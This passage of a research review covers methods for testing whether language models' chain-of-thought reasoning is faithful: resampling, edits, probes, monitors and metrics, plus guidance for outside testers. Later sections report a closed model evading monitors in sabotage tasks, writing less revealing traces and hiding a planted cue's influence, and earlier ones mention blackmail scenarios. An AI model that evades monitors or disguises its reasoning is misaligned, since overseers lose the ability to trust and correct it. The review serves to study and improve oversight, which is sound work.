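Resampling uses on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. Most of the older tests, including the errors that Lanham and colleagues planted, use off-policy text, which the model would probably not have written there. Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of text by inserting sentences intended to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing. These sentences gave the model a reason to reconsider, such as a doubt, an ethical concern, or an alternative.

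The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model's trace, or came from a different trace by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, Macar and colleagues sampled many next sentences from the model itself and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while the on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

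The table shows how often the model continued its previous line of thought as if the inserted sentence were not there. It also includes a similar test on maths problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored, blackmail (%) | Ignored, whistleblowing (%) | Ignored, maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Another model's trace | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
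| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |

In the first two scenarios, the model ignored on-policy sentences least often, but in maths it ignored them most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a doubt about a strategy does. Off-policy edits may therefore be less misleading in arithmetic than in decisions about how to act.

The on-policy sentences may also have had other advantages. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came directly after a speculative idea and so responded to something specific. Also, a model that readily produces a doubt at some point may already be close to changing course there, whereas an experimenter can insert a handwritten doubt anywhere. Either advantage would lead one to expect larger effects from on-policy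 text. Even so, the larger effects mean that when a model ignores an off-policy edit, the experimenter can't conclude that it was ignoring its own reasoning before the edit.

### When the edit changes what it measures

An edit can also change how the model uses the rest of the trace. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, using gpt-oss-20b and sums of two three-digit numbers. They used a script to produce 256 traces in the model's usual style. For 111 + 435, the trace works through 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. They then altered one number, for example changing 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, and recorded what the model wrote next.

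If the model relies on the written number, it should now write 641. It followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time at this step, and 39.3% on average across all steps. At a step where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that in the other half of cases, the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace.

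Another of their results weakens that reading. The trace contains 511 twice, as the result of the first addition and at the start of the next, and the original edit changed only the second occurrence. When Kang and colleagues changed both, the model followed the altered number every time. When they changed the final sum in both places where it appears, the model gave the altered sum 99.2% of the time. The model may just have copied the sum, so this doesn't show that it had no answer of its own. But the low rates for single edits seem to come largely from the contradictions those edits created.

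To test this more directly, Kang and colleagues controlled the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. They recorded attention patterns from unedited traces and forced the model to use them while reading edited ones. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time instead of 21.1%. With patterns recorded from edited traces, the rate was 14.7%, so the increase did not come just from fixing the attention. The model therefore seems to normally draw less on a number that conflicts with the surrounding text. The editing test may greatly understate how much the model relies on the numbers in an unedited trace.

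The forced pattern also takes away some of the model's ability to respond to a mistake, so the 73.3% doesn't measure normal reliance either. The effect was weaker at most other steps, and the sums are small enough that the model may not need a trace.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit, and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3%, the model openly corrected the error. In 13.3%, it carried the error through its working but gave the right answer, and in 3.3% it carried the error into the final answer. In the remaining 10%, it added a step that cancelled the error. For example, when an edit changed the start of the working for 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, the model subtracted 325 and reached the correct sum of 427.

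They count these cancelling steps as justification of an answer the model had already derived, but the example doesn't require that explanation. The model could have found 325 by subtracting the 175 in the question from the 500 in the trace, so it could have repaired the working without knowing the total. The cases where the model carried the error through its working and then gave the correct sum are better evidence that it had another way of reaching the answer.

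Kang and colleagues did not test resampling, which should be less prone to this problem because the model writes every replacement itself and has no planted contradiction to correct. Importance++ loses some of this advantage because it keeps only the continuations that no longer contain an idea, and for a resilient idea these may be very unusual. An experimenter who has to edit a trace by hand should change every copy of the altered number, then repeat the test with only one copy changed. If the model follows the edit only when the copies agree, its failure to follow a single edit is not evidence that its answer was already fixed.

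## Where internal and behavioural checks agree and disagree

Two studies may disagree about whether a trace mattered because they used different models, questions or methods. Running internal and behavioural checks on the same traces rules out the first two explanations. In the few studies that do this, the checks often disagree. It is hard to tell which check is right, because that depends on how the researchers established which traces were really post-hoc.

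### Probes and a monitor on hinted questions

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared probes with a chain-of-thought monitor on three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B with thinking on, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, AQuA, the science set ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once per option with a hint pointing to that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer planted in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag in the prompt marking the correct choice.

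Suppose a model answers A without a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin call a case motivated if a hint towards B makes the model answer B, resistant if the model still answers A despite that hint, and aligned if the hint points to A and the model answers A. Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted option, so an observer who sees only one response can't easily tell them apart. Their test was to distinguish the two, and they used keywords to exclude traces that mentioned an expert's hint or a tag.

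The monitor, GPT-5-nano, read the hinted prompt, the whole trace, the answer and a description of the hint. Its task was to estimate how likely the model was to have answered differently without the hint. The probes were non-linear and used activations from the last layer, either just before the trace or at its end.

The pre-trace probes did about as well as the monitor, which had the whole trace. The probes at the end of the trace did better than the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. The paper plots these AUCs but doesn't give the figures. For a related task, in which a pre-trace probe had to separate motivated cases from both of the other kinds, it reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.82.

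However, the probes may not have detected the hint's influence. In aligned cases, the hint names the option the model would choose anyway, which is usually the correct one. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and follows hints equally often whether they are right or wrong. Then 80% of the hints in aligned cases name the correct option, compared with about 7% in motivated cases. A detector that used only whether the hinted option was correct would have an AUC of about 0.87. A probe could use the model's own preference among the options in the same way, and GPT-5-nano could solve the question itself. The paper has no baseline to measure this effect.

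As in *Reasoning Theater*, the probes also had an advantage over the monitor because they learned from many labelled examples.

Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had named. At the end of the trace, they were correct more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had resisted the hint. A probe can therefore recover a hint that did not decide the answer. For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, probe accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the trace, fell almost to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 by the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But these probes read one token at a time, so the dip may only mean that individual tokens in the middle of a trace carry little information about the hint.

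### Traces that people have labelled

The hint experiments define a motivated answer by comparing two runs. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, instead asked two annotators to mark individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. The more than 1,000 traces came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answering 378 questions on logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. The annotators classed about 42% of the unfaithful traces as post-hoc reasoning and most of the others as having gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

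Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used these labels to test several detectors. One was a step-removal metric supplied with the benchmark. For a trace with $T$ steps and a final answer $a$, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a \mid \text{trace}) - P(a \mid \text{trace without step } i)\big|.$$

A high score means that removing one step changes the probability of the answer a lot, which should indicate a faithful trace. A second metric measured how much the distribution of forced answers moved from one step to the next, and more movement should also indicate a faithful trace. A third used a language-inference model to count the steps that did not follow from the question and the earlier steps. The last detector was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the question, the options and the full response and rated how unfaithful the reasoning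 was.

The table shows the AUC for separating unfaithful from faithful traces, with each detector used as intended.

| Detector | All answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Movement of forced answers | 0.374 | 0.519 | 0.341 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Judge, same 633 traces | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Judge, all 1,303 traces | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

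The step-removal metric did worse than guessing because unfaithful traces usually got the higher score. Classifying every trace with a wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696 on the 633 traces, better than any of the metrics. That rule requires knowing the correct answers, so it is a baseline rather than a practical detector. It works because 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ended in a wrong answer.

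Comparing wrong answers only with other wrong answers removes this advantage. None of the metrics then did detectably better than chance, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a small effect. The judge still had some success, with an AUC of 0.679, but part of that came from differences between the models. Within each model, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.66.

### Why removing steps can point the wrong way

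Angdembay and colleagues attribute the reversed result to how easily a model can recover a missing step. In a hypothetical example, a model knows how to solve a problem and gives its answer a probability of 0.96 after a three-step trace. Removing each step in turn lowers the probability only to 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, an average drop of 0.02, because the model can redo the missing work.

Suppose a hint leads the model to an answer it would not have reached otherwise, and the model writes three reasoning steps to support that answer. The tester then removes the hint and rescores the trace. The answer has a probability of 0.90 with all three steps, and 0.60, 0.45 and 0.75 when each step is removed in turn, so the average change is 0.30. This second trace would score as far more faithful than the first, even though the hint determined its answer.

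Angdembay and colleagues found this pattern in traces they had produced with hints. They took problems that a model had answered wrongly, hinted at the correct answer, and kept the traces in which the model changed its answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces from problems the model had solved without help. On the algebra problems, the metric's AUC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They acknowledge that the design favours this result, because a model can more easily recover a missing step on a problem it has solved unaided.

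The explanation fits the human-labelled traces less well, because those prompts contained no added hint. If a model had settled on its answer after reading the question, it should still give that answer when a step is removed, because the question remains. Among correct answers, removing a step changed the probability by an average of 0.405 in traces labelled unfaithful and 0.230 in those labelled faithful. The forced answers also changed more in the traces labelled unfaithful. Both results suggest that the answers in those traces were less settled at the start than those in traces labelled faithful.

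The annotators' labels and the metric may therefore measure different things. A model unsure of an answer may write a patchy argument that looks like rationalisation to a reader but still influences its final answer. In that case, the metric is a poor detector of what the annotators call unfaithful, but it may correctly indicate that the model needed the text. Question difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, because a model can recover from a missing step more easily on easy questions.

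Removing text can also exaggerate how much a model depends on its reasoning. *Why2Speak* reports that disrupting the expected format is enough to change some decisions, so the raw rate of changed decisions greatly overestimates this dependence. When neutral filler replaced the reasoning as a control, the remaining dependence was modest but statistically reliable.

### What the annotators could see

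Human labels are a questionable standard because the annotators could not see the model's internal process. They were told to judge whether a trace reflected that process using only the question, the trace and the answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they used visible signs as a substitute. In the post-hoc reasoning category, the most common sign was a trace that argued at length for the chosen option and said little about the others. A model could write such a trace after settling on its answer, but it could also write one by finding a good argument for one option and not looking further.

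One of their published examples asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and has kept its meaning, and correctly concluded that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but no step in it contradicts another. Even if one did, we could not tell from the contradiction when the model chose its answer.

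The annotators' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But this was measured after they had discussed disputed cases and discarded those they could not resolve. It shows that two people could apply the same criteria, but it doesn't show whether the criteria identify what happened inside the model.

The labels also changed between versions. The benchmark's paper reports 185 correct answers with unfaithful traces, while the release that Angdembay and colleagues used has 107, even though it contains more labelled traces overall. About 52% of unfaithful traces ended in wrong answers in the earlier version, compared with 69% in the release. The annotators may also have known which answers were wrong, which could have made them more suspicious of the reasoning behind them.

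The judge's success is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-4o-mini read the same kind of text as the annotators, and its instructions listed similar faults, including post-hoc rationalisation and steps that do not support the answer. An AUC of 0.782 shows that it could often predict the annotators' judgement, but does not show that it could detect an answer the model had settled beforehand.

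### Probes on the labelled traces

Angdembay and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the human labels from the two open-weight models' activations. The probes used the last token of the finished response, so they can't show when an answer formed. The table gives the AUC at the best layer. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong with shuffled labels, allowing for the choice of layer.

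| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 (p = 0.01–0.03) | 0.759 (p = 0.19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.616 (p = 0.32) | 0.701 (p = 0.014) |

The probes succeeded on wrong answers in Llama and on correct answers in Qwen, but this does not show that the two models represent unfaithfulness differently. Llama had the higher AUC on correct answers, but only 26 of those traces were labelled unfaithful, too few to rule out chance. Probes trained on wrong answers also failed on correct ones, and vice versa. The two groups may involve different processes, or the samples may have been too small to reveal a shared one.

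Internal and behavioural checks complemented each other in one case. On Llama's 144 wrong answers, the judge had an AUC of 0.599 and the probe 0.656, but their scores were almost uncorrelated. Averaging the two scores raised the AUC to 0.699. The probe's scores seem to contain information that the judge's lack, although the true gain over the judge alone could be as small as 0.02.

#### Training on rationalisations made to order

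Researchers can add to the few labelled traces by instructing models to write more. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the correct answer to maths problems and told them to write convincing reasoning that led to it. The team then trained probes to distinguish this reasoning from traces in which the same model had solved the problem itself. The probes did better than chance in all seven models, with AUCs of up to 0.81 on new examples.

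Probes trained on the instructed rationalisations did not carry over to the human-labelled traces. In Llama, the average AUC across layers was 0.431 on wrong answers and 0.557 on correct ones, neither reliably above chance. In Qwen, the average on correct answers was 0.517. A model instructed to justify an answer may differ internally from one that does so unprompted, and a probe may learn to recognise the instructed task.

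Probes trained on the hinted traces did a little better. In Llama, they had an average AUC of 0.616 on the human-labelled wrong answers (p = 0.017), even though every hinted trace ended in a correct answer. A probe trained only on the questions did not transfer, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result. The same test failed in Qwen, but an exploratory version trained on logic questions gave a weak positive result.

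The hinted traces are also an unreliable standard, because many of the hint's supposed effects could have been ordinary variation between runs. When Llama tried the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them. A stricter test used problems that the model had failed repeatedly. The Llama result was about the same size, but with only 47 hinted traces it was no longer statistically significant.

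### Building in the right answer

Researchers can alter the facts a model relies on so that they know, without human judgement, which explanation should be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made two altered versions of a model for each question. For the question of whether Rihanna is a singer, one version was altered to treat her as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first version.

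A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often metrics did this on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that require combining several facts. Guessing would succeed half the time. The table shows the range over the four tasks for the tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
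|---|---|---|
| Cutting the explanation short | 0.47–0.75 | 0.29–0.47 |
| Replacing it with filler | 0.43–0.82 | 0.27–0.55 |
| Planting mistakes | 0.44–0.58 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51–0.61 | 0.51–0.58 |

On fact checking, the filler test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma, so a result from one model may not hold for another. The paper states that no metric exceeds 0.50 for every model and task, but its figures show that paraphrasing narrowly did, and the margin was statistically significant in five of the eight cases.

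These scores come from versions of the tests that measure changes in probability. Versions that only record whether the answer changed scored far lower. On fact checking with Qwen, the filler test's score fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Most of that drop must come from ties, since two explanations often get the same yes-or-no result and the calculation counts a tie as a failure. Anyone running these tests should record probabilities where the model's interface provides them.

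The constructed standard has its own weaknesses. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' beliefs by putting the new facts in the prompt, and supplied the explanations instead of letting the models write them. The unfaithful explanation therefore contradicted the prompt, and Kang and colleagues found that a model relies less on text that conflicts with its surroundings. The edits also seem to have failed on the analogies, where the models gave the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the unfaithful one in more than half of the pairs. Finally, knowing which fact a model used doesn't show when it reached its answer.

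Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) also used constructed ground truth, in *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*. According to Angdembay and colleagues, metrics that alter the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer had AUCs below chance in that study. The reversed result therefore does not depend only on the FaithCoT-Bench labels.

### Reading results together

Internal and behavioural checks agree best when the answer is fixed very early, as with DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, or very late, as on the Parity task. For cases in between, the combined results are more informative than any single result.

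| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the answer early, but the model can't state it when stopped | The activations contain information related to the answer | Whether the model has combined that information into an answer, or the forced-answer prompt failed |
| The model can state the answer early, but a misleading trace overturns it | The model has a provisional answer and uses the text it reads | Whether the model's own reasoning would ever overturn the answer |
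| The answer stays the same under both deletion and resampling | The model doesn't need the trace and nearly always reaches this answer | Whether the early answer causes the final one, and whether the trace is faithful |
| Deletion changes the answer, but resampling does not | The model reliably works out the answer in the trace | Which steps it needs |
| A hint that the trace never mentions shifts the answer gradually | The text carries some of the hint's influence | Whether the model chose the hinted answer at once and then argued for it |

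The first pattern can arise when a probe reads only part of the answer, such as the carries in Dalton's addition problems. The tester should also try a second forced-answer prompt, as Mo and colleagues did, before concluding that the model holds an answer it can't state.

Cox and colleagues found the second pattern on Anachronisms. Such an answer is better described as "available early" than as "fixed", which is too strong. Resampling can show how often the model changes it without outside interference.

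The third pattern is the best behavioural evidence for an early answer. A pre-trace probe that beats a text-only baseline would also show that the answer can be read from the activations. Resampling alone cannot distinguish the fourth pattern from the third, as in the multiplication example, so both tests are worth running.

The fifth pattern comes from Macar and colleagues' transplants of hinted traces. A probe for the final answer, applied before the trace begins, could help interpret this pattern, but it could not predict which runs with the same question and hint would end in the hinted answer. Identical prompts produce identical activations at the last prompt token, so any variation between runs must arise after the trace begins, and only resampling can measure it.

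### The case for each kind of check

Behavioural tests work on models whose weights are secret, so people outside the lab can run them. Shen and colleagues could delete steps and plant mistakes in traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Angdembay and colleagues could train probes only on the two open-weight models. But some behavioural measures require the probabilities of possible answers as well as the text, and the benchmark has no results for the closed models on those metrics.

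These tests also address whether the model needed its reasoning, which no probe can settle by reading activations alone. But an unchanged answer can have several explanations.

Internal checks can follow an answer through a trace without interrupting the model. They can also find influences that the text omits, such as a hint that can be read from the activations even though the trace never mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that researchers should use activations to validate claims about reasoning, because a model may use several internal pathways while its trace describes only one. Internal checks require weights and labels, however, and a probe's results are only as good as its labels. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) points out that probes classify activations at a fixed layer or position, so one probe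 cannot show how information moves through the model as it writes.

Internal measures can also disagree with one another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a reasoning trace. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

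Across five models and four sets of questions, overlap predicted causal effect poorly. An above-average overlap made an above-average effect only 8% more likely. Removing random features instead of the shared ones had almost no effect, so the shared features did matter. But Wang and colleagues studied only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, and they read the activations at the point of answering. Many of the shared features may represent that answer. Removing them would then lower its probability whether or not the trace had helped produce it.

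A switch to a predicted answer would be easier to interpret than a fall in probability. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes interventions on the activations that each have a known target answer, and tests whether the model switches to it. The design also includes a standard behavioural test on the same items, so researchers can measure directly how far the two kinds of check differ.

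## Planning and reporting a check from outside the lab

Many disagreements between checks come from the questions, thresholds and labels that experimenters chose before running anything. An outside tester can avoid some of these problems by making those choices in a sensible order and writing them down before running the check. But the developer of a closed model decides what testers may see, and planning can't remove that obstacle.

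### Stating the claim and choosing the questions

The plan should start with one of the four claims, about decoding, stating, distributions or causes, and describe a result that would count against it. For example, it could predict that on at least half the questions, when the model is forced to answer before writing its first sentence, its answer will match its most common final answer in at least 90 of 100 tries. "The model decides early" is too vague to test. The example prediction covers only what the model can state, so a claim about causes would need its own entry in the plan.

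The test works best with questions that the model gets partly right without reasoning. Reasoning can't improve the answers if they are all correct already, and the test has little chance of finding an early answer if the model never succeeds without reasoning. Han and colleagues used some question sets that were useful in this respect and some that were less so. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the DecisionDepth puzzles when it had to answer directly. On a public set of logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B got 58% right directly and 85% after reasoning, so that set should contain some questions the model can answer from the start and some it can answer only by reasoning.

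Resampling needs questions on which the model's answers vary, and a short pilot can find them. For the résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues ran every prompt 100 times and kept eight on which the answers varied, with an average of 46.3% "yes". This selection limits what the results show about other questions, so the tester should report how many questions the pilot removed and why.

The main test also needs fresh runs. Macar and colleagues required their hinted questions to show a ten-point difference between the shares of hinted answers with and without the hint. When both shares are near 50%, chance alone can easily produce that difference in 100 runs with the hint and 100 without. A rule like theirs may therefore admit questions on which the hint has no effect.

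### Fixing thresholds and reporting failures

Han and colleagues wrote their decision rule before training any probes. To conclude that a probe was reading the next candidate and not the final answer, they required at least 150 questions, accuracy for the next candidate at least 0.15 above its baseline, and a gap of at least 0.10 between the two margins. They also used a score that compares accuracy with chance,

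$$z = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $p_0$ is the baseline and $n$ the number of questions. The next candidate had to score at least 3 and the final answer less than 3.

The score depends heavily on $n$. In the main DecisionDepth sample of 353 responses, the probe for the final answer was 0.035 above its baseline, giving a $z$ of 1.70, which counts as unreadable. In a looser sample of 883 responses, the margin was only slightly larger, at 0.045, but $z$ was 3.45, which counts as readable. A score below the threshold therefore doesn't show that a signal is absent, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. A tester who wants to claim there was no early answer should say in advance how small a signal would be negligible, and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

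The plan should also list the controls, such as shuffled labels and planted signals for a probe, and state the result each one must give for the main result to count.

Han and colleagues logged every change to their plan in a time-stamped record. Because the record isn't public, they call their analyses "pre-specified" rather than "preregistered". An outside tester can publish the plan but keep the questions private until the test ends, so that no developer can train on them.

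Failed runs belong in the results. Han and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by intervening on its activations, but the interventions failed the checks set for them. They reported the failure and did not treat it as evidence against Cox and colleagues' steering results. If they had left out the failed checks, readers might have taken the unchanged answers as a finding.

### Running the cheap checks first

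A trace of 80 sentences has 81 places to stop, counting the start. The table shows the number of completions needed for 20 such traces, one per question.

| Check | Completions | Control over the trace needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answers, 20 per question | 400 short | No, if the service can switch reasoning off |
| Full runs from the start, 100 per question | 2,000 long | No |
| Forced answer at every stop | 1,620 short | Yes |
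| The same with a second answer prefix | 1,620 short | Yes |
| Resampling at every tenth sentence, 100 continuations each | 18,000 long | Yes |
| Resampling at every sentence, 100 continuations each | 162,000 long | Yes |

The last check, resampling at every sentence, needs 100 times as many completions as the forced answers, and each one is much longer. Suppose a sentence has 25 tokens and a continuation averages 1,000 tokens, half the length of a trace. Resampling would then produce about 160 million tokens, which would cost about $1,600 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. The forced answers produce perhaps 16,000 tokens, although the model also has to process about 1.6 million tokens of question and trace to give them.

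Checks that need few runs may make sentence-by-sentence resampling unnecessary. If 100 full runs from the start split evenly between two answers, the tester can say that the prompt did not fix the answer. Resampling is worth the extra runs only when the tester wants to know where in the trace the answer changed.

Even then, the tester can stop at every tenth sentence first, then at the sentences in between only in stretches where the distribution of answers changes. If each trace has one such stretch, its nine extra stops add 18,000 continuations, for a total of 36,000. This shortcut will miss a stretch where one sentence shifts the answers and another shifts them back.

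### How much 100 continuations can show

If a share $p$ of $n$ continuations gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 continuations and a share near 50%, this is about 10 percentage points either way. Measuring a sentence's effect means comparing two shares, which adds their errors together. Suppose the set that keeps the sentence has 100 continuations, and the set that replaces it has only 50 left after the filter removes replacements that mean the same thing. The margin on the difference is

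$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{0.25}{50}} = 0.17,$$

so the tester can't distinguish a measured shift of less than about 17 points from chance. A true shift of exactly 17 points would pass this test only half the time. To detect a shift four times out of five, it would have to be about 24 points.

Testing many sentences makes false alarms likely. If none of the 1,600 sentences had any effect, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 80 of them. Results for neighbouring sentences are also linked, because they share a set of continuations. If that set contains too many correct answers by chance, the first of the two sentences will look helpful and the second harmful. The simplest remedy is to use the first pass only as a search, then run new continuations for the few sentences that stand out and report only the new figures.

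A unanimous result has a margin too. If all 100 continuations agree, other answers could still occur in up to about 3% of runs.

More continuations also don't make up for having few questions. If the answer settled early in 12 of 20 traces, the share among all similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, however precisely the tester measured each trace.

### Working with a closed model

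An ordinary user of a closed model may not see the trace at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, the user interface supplied summaries of the reasoning inconsistently, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Even when a summary is available, it is a poor substitute for the trace, because a hint missing from the summary may still appear in the trace, and truncating the summary leaves the reasoning itself unchanged.

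Services differ in what they allow and may change it without much notice, so a tester should record the date and model version. The tester should also check whether the service returns the raw trace, whether it accepts a partial trace written by the user, and whether it gives the probabilities of possible answers. If the documentation is unclear about partial traces, the tester can put an arbitrary number in one and ask for the number at the end. If the model can't repeat it, the service has probably discarded the text. If the model can, the service may still have treated the text as part of an ordinary reply rather than as reasoning.

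A tester who can't control the model's written reasoning can still count how often each answer appears over repeated runs, reverse questions, and add hints to see whether the final answer acknowledges them. Asking for an immediate answer is a less reliable test, because the model may still reason where the tester can't see it. In its own tests, OpenAI can prevent Astra from reasoning, but it has no current plans to offer users that setting.

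#### Open-weight models as stand-ins

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models provide their full chain of thought, so outsiders can run every check on them. A positive result would show that a model of this kind can settle on an answer before writing its reasoning and that the method can detect this, but not how often it happens in Astra.

Even two closed models from the same developer can differ widely in what they can solve without written reasoning. AISI measured this on mathematics problems, rating difficulty by the time a person would need. Astra solved half of the problems that take 30.9 minutes, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the gap is even roughly right, though, Astra could have an answer before it writes any reasoning on many questions where an older or smaller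 model would need to write its reasoning first.

The architecture may also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass each token through the same layers more than once. A probe that works at one layer of an ordinary model has no obvious counterpart in a looped model.

A tester can at least run the same prompt-only tests on the open-weight model and the model it stands in for. If the results differ, the open-weight model is a bad substitute on those questions. If they match, the comparison is more reasonable, but two models can give the same answers through different internal computations.

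### What outsiders can check about Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which it was told to do so. That qualification does not apply to the whole decrease, because the system card also reports that Astra's traces were less revealing when nobody had told it to hide anything.

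| Finding in the system card | What an outsider needs to repeat it |
|---|---|
| A monitor that reads only traces detects less about Astra's behaviour than about Sol's | Raw traces from both models |
| Astra follows instructions about how to write its trace far more often | Raw traces from both models |
| Astra can do more without reasoning | A setting that prevents reasoning |
| Astra's actions and final answers reveal more than Sol's | Prompts, outputs and tool calls |
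| Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks | OpenAI's monitors and its copies of internal systems |

Ordinary users can check only the fourth finding, the one on which Astra improved. In two of the tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted cue more often than Sol's did. Anyone with access to both models could run a hint test to check this.

AISI has independently checked the second and third findings. In its tests, Astra followed instructions about its trace in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI's figures, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, were 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. AISI had little time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

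Apollo Research, a non-governmental evaluator, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and to its traces for two of them. It had no access to Sol's traces, so it could not check the comparison in OpenAI's statement. Two days would also be a short time for resampling, which requires an interface that accepts partial traces. Running 162,000 continuations in that time would mean finishing almost one every second, around the clock.

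Anyone who does get the traces should compare them at equal length. Much of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty. Among longer traces, the gap largely closed on several tests, but two still showed a gap. In one, on health questions, a planted patient opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reason in its trace looked independent of that opinion.

OpenAI reports results for tests of misbehaviour that have at least three positive cases. With three cases, a monitor's detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. OpenAI dismisses one apparent difference between the models because it came from just two missed cases.

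None of these findings shows when Astra's answers become fixed. The tests in which Astra answered without reasoning come closest, since a model that can solve a problem without a trace could already have the answer before it starts writing one. But Astra might still work through the problem when allowed to, and reach a different answer. To find out, someone would have to make Astra answer partway through its traces and resample the rest of each trace from the same points.

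### What the embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test internal models with their chains of thought visible, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The pledged access would be broader and more continuous.

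Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its pledge. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. The access probably covers raw traces, and perhaps partial ones if the risk teams use them. Model architecture is off limits, however, which could make it hard to record activations layer by layer or explain a probe's results.

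OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Their access is narrower, and each has a particular task.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will be able to read raw traces from a handful of models, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

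Apollo Research's task is closer to the question of whether a model's answer is fixed before its written reasoning. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether monitors could detect reasoning about subverting safeguards. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team will get whatever reasoning traces are available and can query versions of models saved during training.

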